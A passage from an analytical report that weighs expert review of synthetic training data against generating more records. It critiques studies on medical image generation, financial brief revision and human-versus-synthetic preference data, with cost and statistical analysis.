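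If those were 831 independent checks, the share of invalid labels would be 15%, with an interval of 12% to 17%. But labels from the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. If the model reads "CA" as cancer in a passage about a cardiac arrest, it may list a tumour, a biopsy and a chemotherapy drug. The student would count three errors, but they all come from one misreading. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which applies the same idea as Kohli's formula for models that share mistakes:

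effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of labels, *m* is the average number per passage (16.6), and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same passage. Zhao and colleagues don't report how the errors were spread across the passages, so ρ is unknown.

| Assumed correlation ρ | Effective sample size | 95% interval for invalid labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 831 | 12–17% |
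| 0.2 | 202 | 10–20% |
| 1 | 50 | 7–27% |

A better design would check fewer labels per passage and cover more passages. With ρ at 0.2, checking four labels in each of 200 passages would give an effective sample of 500, from slightly fewer labels than the student checked. The reviewer would have to read 150 more passages, but at 100 words each that would take little more than an hour.

The student also checked only the labels the model had listed. A disease the model missed would not count as an error, so the 85% does not measure how complete the labels are.

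Even so, the labels were good enough for their purpose. In one test, a small search model ranked 39.5% of the relevant passages among its top 100 results before training, and 60.4% after training on the synthetic labels alone. GPT-4o judged which passages were relevant, so the test itself may contain errors. Some irrelevant labels are acceptable in search because the user still reads the results, but a 15% error rate would be unacceptable in a dataset used to teach a model drug doses.

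## Cell images and financial briefs: experts give judgments and a model makes the corrections

A sample audit repairs only the few records that the expert reads. Some teams instead collect an expert's judgments on a limited number of records and have a model use them to improve the rest, so the expert never edits anything. He and colleagues did something similar when they turned experts' explanations into labelling instructions. In the studies below, a model either learns to predict the expert's verdict or rewrites a text in response to it. All the records are wholly synthetic, although the skin-disease images start from real photographs.

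### Verdicts on bone marrow cells

*Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (Sun, Butte and colleagues, 2023) is an early medical example. Doctors classify bone marrow cells to diagnose blood cancers, but labelled images are scarce. The team trained a diffusion model on 2,048 real images, 128 for each of 16 cell types. A diffusion model makes a picture by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. The generated images looked realistic but were often biologically wrong. For example, some neutrophils had a nucleus of the wrong shape, and some red blood cells were not red enough.

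A pathologist then judged 3,936 generated images against seven criteria:

- cell size
- shape and size of the nucleus
- share of the cell that the nucleus fills
- colour and consistency of the cytoplasm around it
- pattern of the DNA in the nucleus
- inclusions
- granules

To save time, the pathologist recorded only whether each image was plausible, not which criterion a rejected image had failed. They judged 1,484 images (38%) plausible.

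The team used these verdicts to train a reward model, a second model that takes an image and its intended cell type and predicts whether the pathologist would accept it. The team also trained it on real images paired with random cell types, marking a pair as implausible whenever the type was wrong. These extra examples took no pathologist time and taught the model to reject a convincing image of the wrong cell type.

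Finally, the team trained the generator further, using the reward model's scores. In simple form, the training minimised

L = −mean(r log p) over generated images − β × mean(log p) over real images

Here *r* is the reward model's score for an image, from 0 (implausible) to 1 (plausible), and *p* is the probability that the generator would produce that image when asked for that cell type. Making L small means making high-scoring images more probable. An image with a score of 0.9 pulls the generator nine times as hard as one with a score of 0.1, so the generator mostly learns from its own better work. The second term keeps it close to real cells, and β sets how closely. (Sun and colleagues print the formula with 1 standing for an implausible image, which would have the opposite effect if taken literally, but their description makes the intention clear.)

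### Effects on plausibility and on a classifier

A pathologist judged 400 images the generator made before this training and 400 it made afterwards. The share judged plausible rose from 21% to 75%.

The true gain may be smaller than 54 points. The 21% is below the 38% that the pathologist had accepted from the same generator in the first round. Chance can't explain a gap that large, so the pathologist probably applied a stricter standard the second time. Measured from 38%, the gain would be 37 points. The comparison is fair if the standard was equally strict for both sets of 400, but Sun and colleagues don't say that the pathologist was unaware of which set was which. They also don't report a second opinion on any image, so some of the improvement could reflect one pathologist's taste.

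The test on real cells is more convincing. The team trained the same classifier on different sets of 2,048 images each and tested each version on 512 real images.

| Images used to train the classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.3 |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback from a cell-type classifier | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's verdicts only | 71.8 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's verdicts and relabelled real images | 75.8 |
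| Real | 79.0 |

The full method closed 83% of the gap between synthetic and real images. About 11 of the 15 points gained came from the pathologist's verdicts and the other 4 from the relabelled real images. Automatic feedback, which only checked whether an image looked like its cell type, added 3 points, so the pathologist contributed information that the existing labels lacked.

The share of real images with a similar synthetic counterpart rose from 57% to 85%, so the feedback didn't make the generator repeat a few safe pictures, which is a risk with this kind of feedback.

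Sun and colleagues don't report how long the pathologist took. At my guess of ten seconds an image, 3,936 verdicts would take about 11 hours and cost about $1,100 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. Even a tenth of the verdicts, which would take about an hour, improved the classifier significantly.

However, the team didn't test an obvious alternative, which was to train a classifier only on the 1,484 synthetic images the pathologist had approved while giving feedback. At the same acceptance rate, the pathologist would have needed about 15 hours to approve a full set of 2,048. The trained generator can produce any number of images without more expert time, but about a quarter of them will be implausible. Whether the reward model was worth building therefore depends on how many images a project needs, and the study doesn't show how many would justify it.

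The pathologist could also add distinctions that the original labels lacked. The real dataset grouped two forms of neutrophil together, although a high share of the less mature "band" form can indicate an acute infection. The pathologist labelled the two forms in synthetic images, and the team used those labels to teach the generator the difference. The reported accuracy for telling them apart was 72%, better than guessing but too low for diagnosis.

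### A dermatologist's checklist applied by a model

Researchers soon tried variations on this design. The survey *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes MINIM, a system in which clinicians' ratings trained a reward model over several rounds. *PrefPaint* (2025) used experts' yes-or-no feedback to train an image model without a reward model.

In *Doctor Approved* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a dermatologist wrote criteria instead of judging images. Each of 20 skin diseases got a five-point checklist covering location, lesion type, shape and size, colour, and texture. Vitiligo patches, for example, should be white or pale, with clear borders and normal skin texture.

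The generator turned each real photograph of one disease into two pictures of another, keeping the body part the same but changing the lesion. GPT-4o marked both pictures against the checklist for the new disease, and the one that met more criteria won. If neither met more than two, both lost. The team collected 1,024 such pairs and tried using them either to train a reward model like the one for bone marrow cells or for direct preference optimisation, which trains the generator on the winners and losers themselves.

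The researchers then trained two classifiers, one small and one stronger, on 3,100 real photographs, with or without an equal number of synthetic ones. The table shows how often each classifier identified the right disease in another 3,100 real photographs, averaged over five runs.

| Training images | Small classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 29.3% | 49.9% |
| Real and synthetic, no feedback | 31.5% | 50.7% |
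| Real and synthetic, reward model | 33.5% | 51.2% |
| Real and synthetic, preference pairs | 38.3% | 55.0% |

The small classifier's 9-point gain includes 2 points from adding synthetic images made from photographs in the same way but without feedback. (Images made from a text prompt alone lowered its accuracy by almost 4 points.) The feedback added 7 points for the small classifier and 4 for the stronger one. These gains are useful, but switching to the stronger classifier added about 20 points without any synthetic data. Real photographs also helped more than synthetic ones. With only 310 real photographs, adding synthetic images raised the stronger classifier's accuracy from 26.5% to 37.4%, compared with 49.9% when it had all 3,100 real photographs.

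### How GPT-4o's feedback compared with experts'

Medical experts scored 200 images from each method against the same checklists. The share that met at least three of the five criteria rose from 18.5% without feedback to 55.5% after training on preference pairs. GPT-4o's average score also rose, from 1.4 criteria to 3.0, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o and the experts gave the same verdict on the same image.

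The closest they come to testing this is a check on 100 real photographs. GPT-4o described each one under the five headings, and a dermatologist rated about 86% of the descriptions at least 3 out of 5. Errors included mistaking medicine powder for pale scales on the skin. The result is reassuring about GPT-4o's ability to describe real photographs, but deciding whether an invented lesion meets a criterion is a different task.

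The team also didn't run a version in which a dermatologist chose the winners, so nobody knows whether expert verdicts would have produced a better generator. The experiment would have been affordable, because accuracy levelled off after about 512 pairs, or 1,024 images. At 30 seconds an image, which is again a guess, judging them all would have taken a dermatologist under nine hours and cost about $850. Writing 20 checklists might take nearly as long, so using GPT-4o saves little expert time at this scale. The main advantage of a checklist is that the team can reuse it for any number of images.

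Experts also judged that 44.5% of the final images met two criteria or fewer. Flawed synthetic images still improved the classifier, but only when combined with real photographs. Similarly, the discharge summaries that clinicians found unacceptable still helped with rare diagnoses. Classifiers trained on synthetic images alone did worse than those trained on real ones.

### Critiques of financial briefs

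With text, a model can read an expert's comments and apply them directly. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) tested this on financial briefs, which are short analyses of a company's performance or prospects. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, wrote 520 questions about publicly traded companies and had three chatbots with web access answer each one.

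They recruited 411 professionals with experience in finance, strategy or corporate analysis. Each was to review ten questions. For each question, the reviewer read the three answers side by side, voted for the best, and wrote what was good about it and what would improve it. This produced 3,853 critiques, or about seven per question.

A language model then revised the answers in one of two ways:

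- **From critiques:** the model received a summary of the reviewers' comments on that question. It had to keep what they praised and make the changes they suggested.
- **From votes:** the model learned only which answer had won. It had to work out for itself what good practice required and add whatever was missing.

For the test, the researchers picked the 50 questions on which reviewers had agreed most strongly. Another 100 professionals rated the winning answer and its two revisions from 1 to 10, without knowing which was which. Each person rated the answers to five questions.

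| | Original winner | Revised from critiques | Revised from votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6.87 | 7.33 | 7.29 |
| Questions on which it had the highest average | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Needed no more work, according to those who chose it as best | 42% | 52% | 41% |

Both revisions improved the average by less than half a point, a small effect of between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation. Ling and colleagues report that both gains are statistically significant. But their test treats the 500 sets of ratings as independent, even though each person supplied five and each question received about ten. This makes the result look more certain than it is, as with the 831 search labels from 50 passages.

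The originals were already the reviewers' favourites, so they had less room for improvement than an average answer. But the unrevised answer was still the best version for 18 of the 50 questions, so a team that replaced every original with a revision would have made about a third of these answers worse.

### Where the gains fell

The weakest original answers gained up to 4 points, while those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Ling and colleagues suggest that restructuring diluted answers that were already specific, and recommend revising only answers below a quality threshold.

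That advice is sensible, but the pattern is partly a statistical artefact. The correlation between an answer's original rating and its gain was −0.90, but the gain is the new rating minus the original one, so some negative correlation is automatic. Even if the original and new ratings were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation would be about −0.71. An answer that averaged 9 or more from about ten people probably also happened to get slightly generous raters. To find the right threshold, one group of raters would need to pick out the weak answers and another would need to rate the revisions.

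Results also varied by topic. Ratings for answers on compliance and regulation, originally the highest of any topic, fell from 7.7 to 7.2 with critiques and to 7.3 with votes. Only 37 ratings cover that topic, so the decline could be due to chance.

The two methods changed different things. Revision from critiques more often altered tables and summaries. Revision from votes was better at cutting irrelevant material, and in one case it reduced a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478. (The model's instructions told it to stay within 20% of the original length, so it got this result by disobeying them.)

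On average, the written comments made no measurable difference, with a gap of 0.04 points between the two methods. The comments may have contained too little to help, since suggestions for improvement averaged 12 words and about a third were blank or no longer than five words. In the pilot round, the most common requests were for better headings and for summaries or tables, which a model could predict without an expert.

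The votes may have contributed little to the revisions. For a winning answer, the instructions were mostly to keep what was already strong and add good practice from the model's own knowledge. A model could follow nearly the same instructions without expert input. Ling and colleagues did not test this, so the study doesn't show how much experts contributed to the improvement beyond choosing which answer to start from.

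### The price of a critique and the missing comparison

At under five minutes each, 3,853 critiques would take at most about 320 hours. Going by the reported session lengths of 20 to 30 minutes, the total would be lower, at 137 to 206 hours. Ling and colleagues paid $15 a session, or about $6,200 in total and $1.60 per critique, excluding any recruitment fees. At the $100 an hour used elsewhere in this report, 137 to 206 hours would cost $13,700 to $20,600.

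The paper compares the five minutes with an estimated two to four hours for an expert to write one answer. But about seven people reviewed each question, so the expert time per question was 16 to 24 minutes. If the estimate for writing is right, writing 520 answers would have taken 5 to 15 times as much expert time as the critiques did.

The team never had experts write answers and doesn't explain where the estimate comes from. The lower cost is therefore an inference, though probably a safe one, because few people could research and write a good brief in 24 minutes. The claim that critiques are a viable alternative to expert writing is much weaker, because nobody compared the revised answers with expert-written ones. The revised answers could be equally good or considerably worse.

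Unlike most of the records in this report, Ling and colleagues' data is meant for evaluating AI systems. The revised answers serve as examples of good work, and the critiques are a source of scoring criteria. They did not train a model on the data, so its effect on downstream performance is unknown. A reference answer rewritten by a language model might also favour systems that write in a similar style.

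Factual errors are a further problem because the reviewers judged how useful and well presented an answer was, and nobody systematically checked the figures. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that revision can introduce false statements and that, without further validation, the method doesn't suit tasks that need precise factual checking. A financial brief with a wrong profit margin could therefore get a better table and a higher rating, and be added to the reference set.

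### Verdicts without reasons

A model trained on verdicts can learn a pattern that correlates with approval and miss the reason for the approval. For example, if most of the rejected images of one cell type were too pale and had the wrong nucleus, a reward model might learn only to score dark images higher. The generator would then make dark cells with the wrong nucleus.

The bone marrow study provides some evidence against this. A generator that had learned only a superficial trick would be unlikely to improve a classifier's performance on real cells so much. The results varied by cell type, however. The pathologist accepted all 25 of the trained generator's basophil images but only 10 of its 25 monocyte images, even though the reward model was trained on 83 approved monocyte images and only 29 approved basophil images. Because the pathologist recorded only yes or no, the verdicts don't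 show which criteria the monocytes failed. Recording a verdict on each of the seven criteria would have taken longer, but the team could have used the results to decide what to fix.

Wang and colleagues tested the value of stated reasons more directly in the skin-disease study. They repeated the training with a one-sentence description of each disease in place of the five-point checklist. The small classifier's accuracy was 32.8% with the short description and 38.3% with the checklist. The stronger classifier showed a similar difference, but its four published scores for the short description are identical to those for the reward-model method, so one set may be a copying error. The checklist also gave GPT-4o more information about each disease, which could explain the gain just as well as the separate criteria do.

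Stated criteria don't remove the risk, because a generator can learn to satisfy the checklist instead of depicting the disease. *CRAFT* (Chung, El Darzi and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same university, shows how this might look. Models wrote the checklists and supplied the reward, and the training used no expert verdicts. The study scored images on four measures: how well an image matches a written description, how well it matches the checklist, how reliably a classifier recognises the disease, and how closely the image resembles a real reference image.

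On photographs of the retina, the synthetic images scored higher than the real ones on the first three measures. For example, the classifier recognised the right condition in 84% of synthetic images and 78% of real ones. The real images scored higher only on resemblance to a real image, because each was compared with itself and scored a perfect 1. Since a synthetic image can't be a truer example of an eye disease than a real one, the synthetic images probably scored higher because they showed more typical cases. A model trained on them might do worse on patients whose disease looks unusual.

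Chung and colleagues call their score a proxy for expert review, not a substitute. They found that adding the synthetic images improved classifiers on all four of their datasets, and that physicians preferred their chest X-rays in a blind comparison. So the training was useful even though the score doesn't reliably measure how realistic an image is.

In finance, the reviewers' reasons were available, but many were about how the answers looked. One question asked for T-Mobile's average profit margin over five years. All nine reviewers chose the answer with a structured table, and one called a rival answer less reliable because it used approximate figures, though exact figures look more reliable even when they are wrong. The version revised from critiques later scored 8.3, against 5.7 for the original, but Ling and colleagues don't report whether either gave the correct margin.

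## What a fixed budget buys: human records against synthetic ones

Money spent on expert time could also buy more synthetic records. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), the closest experiment on this choice, spent the same amount on human and synthetic data and tested the models trained on each. It included no expert correction.

The records were preference data, each with a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. Training started with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the better answers. It then moved to direct preference optimisation, the method from the skin-disease study, in which the model learns to favour the better answer over the worse one.

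For each synthetic record, a small Llama model wrote the prompt and both answers. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared the answers 32 times and labelled the one it chose more often as better. The human records came from existing public datasets. In the best of these, HelpSteer3, people compared answers from AI assistants, so only the labels certainly came from people.

### The two prices

Banerjee and colleagues price a human record at $1.30, based on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 records. A synthetic record cost $0.0102 for helpfulness (answering everyday requests) and $0.0194 for summarization (condensing Reddit posts).

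Judging text can cost far more than producing it, even when no person is involved. Writing the synthetic helpfulness records cost $15.56 in total, while having Qwen compare the answers cost $1,052.67, nearly all of the synthetic price.

| Budget | Human records | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
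| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The team trained three open models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on each source. Each trained model then answered 2,048 test prompts, and another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared every answer with a reference answer. A trained model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

### Early gains and a ceiling

Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars. After that, Llama and Qwen levelled off and Olmo got worse. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

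Human data barely improved the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, HelpSteer3 overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. The team tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so the crossover for Llama and Qwen could be well below $13,000.

On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen could already summarize fairly well before training, and small amounts of human data made it worse. Its win rate fell from 41% to 20% with $300 of human data, and it needed about $7,800 of human data to recover. With $15,600 of human data it reached only 53%, a rate it passed with a few hundred dollars of synthetic data.

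At small budgets, the comparison was unfair to human data because models trained on it got far fewer updates. Every run went through its records twice per stage in batches of 16, so a model with 76 human records got about 10 updates per stage, while one with 9,800 synthetic records got over 1,200. The team didn't try more passes through the human records, which would have added no annotation cost.

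The $13,000 comparison has a different problem, because spending on synthetic records stopped at $1,000. More records from the same small generator would probably have added little. But $13,000 would pay for 100,000 records at 13 cents each, about 13 times the price of the helpfulness records. A stronger generator at that price might have raised the performance ceiling, a possibility Banerjee and colleagues leave open.

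The source of the human data mattered too. Training on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, made all three models worse. Filtering it by topic and score didn't solve the problem. Reddit users also upvote jokes and early comments, so their votes are a poor substitute for the judgments of annotators following instructions.

### Why half the money buys so few human records

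Splitting the budget between the two sources seems an obvious compromise, but the price difference makes an even split very uneven in practice. If *a* is the share of money spent on human records, *h* the price of a human record and *s* the price of a synthetic one, then

human records / synthetic records = a / (1 − a) × s / h

If half the money goes to each, the first fraction is 1 and the ratio is 0.0102 / 1.30, or about 1 to 127, so fewer than 1% of the records would be human. The table shows what other splits of $13,000 would buy at the helpfulness prices.

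| Money spent on human records | Human records | Synthetic records | Human share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 637,000 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 127,000 | 6.6% |
| 95% | 9,500 | 64,000 | 13% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 13,000 | 44% |

Banerjee and colleagues tested splits from 95% to 99%. On average, the mixtures did worse than the better of the two pure sources in nearly every case, and sometimes worse than both. Llama's win rate on summarization was between 52% and 56% with mixed data, compared with 59% with human data alone. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that teams use only one source.

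The evidence doesn't fully support that advice, because every mixture tested contained at least 9,500 human records. The team never tested a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data with a small number of human records added, which is what most projects could afford.

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024), GPT-3.5 wrote claims and questions about real texts, along with their labels or answers. In training sets of 5,000 records, replacing 125 synthetic records with human ones reliably improved the trained models. At $1.30 each, the human records would cost about $160.

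Ashok and May also estimated how many extra synthetic records would match the benefit of 200 human ones. The median estimates for four datasets ranged from 237 to about 37,000, or between 1 and 185 for each human record. If a human record costs 127 times as much as a synthetic one, human records would be the better buy for only one of the four datasets. These estimates come from extrapolating a fitted curve, and they warn against taking the largest ones literally.

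### Crowdworkers and a model as judge

The main weakness of the fixed-budget experiment for a project that needs specialists is that it uses crowdworker prices for human work. Banerjee and colleagues checked whether their conclusions held for prices between $1.00 and $1.60, but specialists cost much more than that.

The scoring is also uncertain. Two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the two agreed 80% of the time, and the model judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. On summarization, the two researchers agreed on only 60% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.21. The model judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, but that is a low standard for summarization, where they often disagreed about which summary was better.

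One language model labelled the synthetic data and another scored the results, so shared biases could have favoured the synthetic data. The scoring instructions for summaries also made conciseness an initial requirement, and models trained on synthetic summaries wrote an average of 92 tokens, against 213 for those trained on human data. A physician reading a discharge summary would probably worry more about a missing drug than an extra sentence.

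### What specialists charge

Recruiters that supply professionals to AI companies advertise hourly pay. Mercor's *Primary Care Medical Doctor*, an advertisement on a job board, is the closest match to record review. It offers $100 to $130 an hour for annotating clinical text and auditing annotated datasets. Mercor's *Medical Expert*, a listing the company is now archiving, offers US physicians $130 to $150 an hour, plus a $30 hourly bonus for top performers. Outlier AI's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026) offers up to $120 an hour.

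These rates are close to ordinary medical pay. Mercor's *Physician* listing, for a survey about doctors' work, pays $128 an hour because the company expects physicians to earn about that much.

Some companies pay far less. DataAnnotation advertises medical work from $50 an hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally of advertised rates by the job site AITraining.jobs, lists medians for medicine and nursing in early December 2026 from $37 to $180, depending on the platform. That range mixes doctors with nurses, and jobs in different countries.

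Pay varies even more across other professions. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, lists advertised hourly rates of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Mercor's average across all fields is $86, according to Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*.

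The $100 an hour assumed so far is therefore at the low end for a US physician, and $130 is more realistic. The AI company's cost is presumably higher, because the recruiter also has to make money. The table shows costs at several wages for the average NIH audit time and for the illustrative clinic-note example, in which one record in five needs editing.

| Hourly pay | Audit a short definition (1.6 min) | Review a note (4.4 min) | Write a note (10 min) |
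|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1.33 | $3.67 | $8.33 |
| $100 | $2.67 | $7.33 | $16.67 |
| $130 | $3.47 | $9.53 | $21.67 |
| $180 | $4.80 | $13.20 | $30.00 |
| $400 | $10.67 | $29.33 | $66.67 |

At $130 an hour, the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues allow for a human record buys 36 seconds of a physician's time. A HelpSteer3 record averages about 1,050 tokens, or roughly 800 words, which takes about three minutes just to read. If medical training records were the same length, each one would cost at least $6.50, and 10,000 would cost at least $65,000 instead of $13,000.

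A physician's comparison might also be worth more than a crowdworker's, since a crowdworker often can't tell which of two medical answers is right. Synthetic medical data might level off sooner for the same reason. An experiment on everyday requests and Reddit posts can't test either possibility.

### The wage behind a $6,000 estimate

The assumed wage can change a published cost comparison more than any other number in it. In *Task-Aware LLM Routing*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 17,880 questions with answers, then used them to train a router, a program that decides which language model should handle each request. Generating them cost $14.34, and they estimate that manual work would have cost more than $6,000.

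They assume 1 minute for an easy question, 3 for a medium one and 15 for a hard one:

4,120 × 1 + 9,640 × 3 + 4,120 × 15 = 94,840 minutes

The total time is about 1,580 hours. Liu and colleagues price it at $30 per eight-hour day, or $3.75 an hour, which gives $5,930, slightly less than the stated total. They also write that some of the questions challenge even annotators with a master's degree or PhD in science or engineering, few of whom would work for that rate.

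At $150 an hour, the same 1,580 hours would cost about $237,000, and manual work would cost about 16,500 times as much as generation instead of 413 times. Assuming a low wage makes the savings from synthetic data look smaller and makes expert review look affordable when it may not be.

The $14.34 also doesn't cover the time people spent checking a sample of the answers. They found nearly 100% of the easy answers correct, 97% of the medium ones and 94.5% of the hard ones.

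The expert's wage matters much less when the choice is between having the same expert write the records or review them. Reviewing the illustrative clinic note is 56% cheaper than writing it, whether the expert earns $50 or $400. The wage becomes decisive when the alternative to expert review doesn't involve an expert.

### Correct the old records or add new ones?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that spends one budget on correcting synthetic records and the same budget on generating more. The nearest equivalent predates modern synthetic data. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, simulated different ways to spend 12,000 crowdworker labels on real text:

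- label 12,000 examples once each
- label 4,000 examples three times each and take the majority
- label 10,000 examples once, then get two more labels for each of the 1,000 that look most suspicious

Buying 2,000 extra examples gave better results than checking every example on all tasks, so checking everything was a poor use of the budget. Correcting only the suspicious labels, using the best of the tested methods for finding them, did slightly better on average than buying extra examples, by 0.1 points for detecting offensive language and 0.4 points for judging whether one sentence implies another. Targeted correction was therefore worth about as much as the extra examples.

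In that simulation, a second label cost the same as a new example. With synthetic records, a physician's review of one clinic note costs $9.53, as much as about 930 new records at the helpfulness price. While more records still improve the model, correction is worth the money only if it helps at least as much as those extra records would. Once the gains have levelled off, the extra records add little or nothing, so correction could be the better use of the money even if its benefit is modest.

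*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of correcting labels but did not compare it with the benefit of adding more data. GPT-4o labelled real images and texts and estimated how likely each label was to be wrong. The researchers then replaced the most doubtful labels with human ones. On questions about radiology images, a model trained only on machine labels got 61.0% right. A model trained after human review of about 30% of the labels got 67.7%, and one trained entirely on human labels got 67.8%.

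But ordinary training on the corrected labels reached only 61.8%. The rest of the gain came from a modified training method that adjusts the weight of the reviewed records. The 30% was also exactly GPT-4o's error rate, which a real team wouldn't know in advance. The experiment used the dataset's existing human labels in place of a reviewer and treated them as always right.

Correction helps less when the records are already good. Liu and colleagues also trained their router on 2,235 synthetic question-answer pairs that people had verified. It scored 0.5425 overall, compared with 0.5397 when trained on unverified data. Most of the unverified answers were already right, and routing requires only a rough estimate of which model suits each question.

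The fixed-budget experiment would need one more arm to compare correction with the alternatives. A team could spend $400 on 39,000 synthetic helpfulness records, the point where the gains had mostly levelled off, and use the remaining $12,600 to correct them. At $1.30 each, crowdworkers could check about 9,700. If the records were medical and as long as those in HelpSteer3, physicians at $6.50 each could check about 1,900. Every record would already have 32 votes from Qwen, so the team could start with the records where those votes were most closely split.
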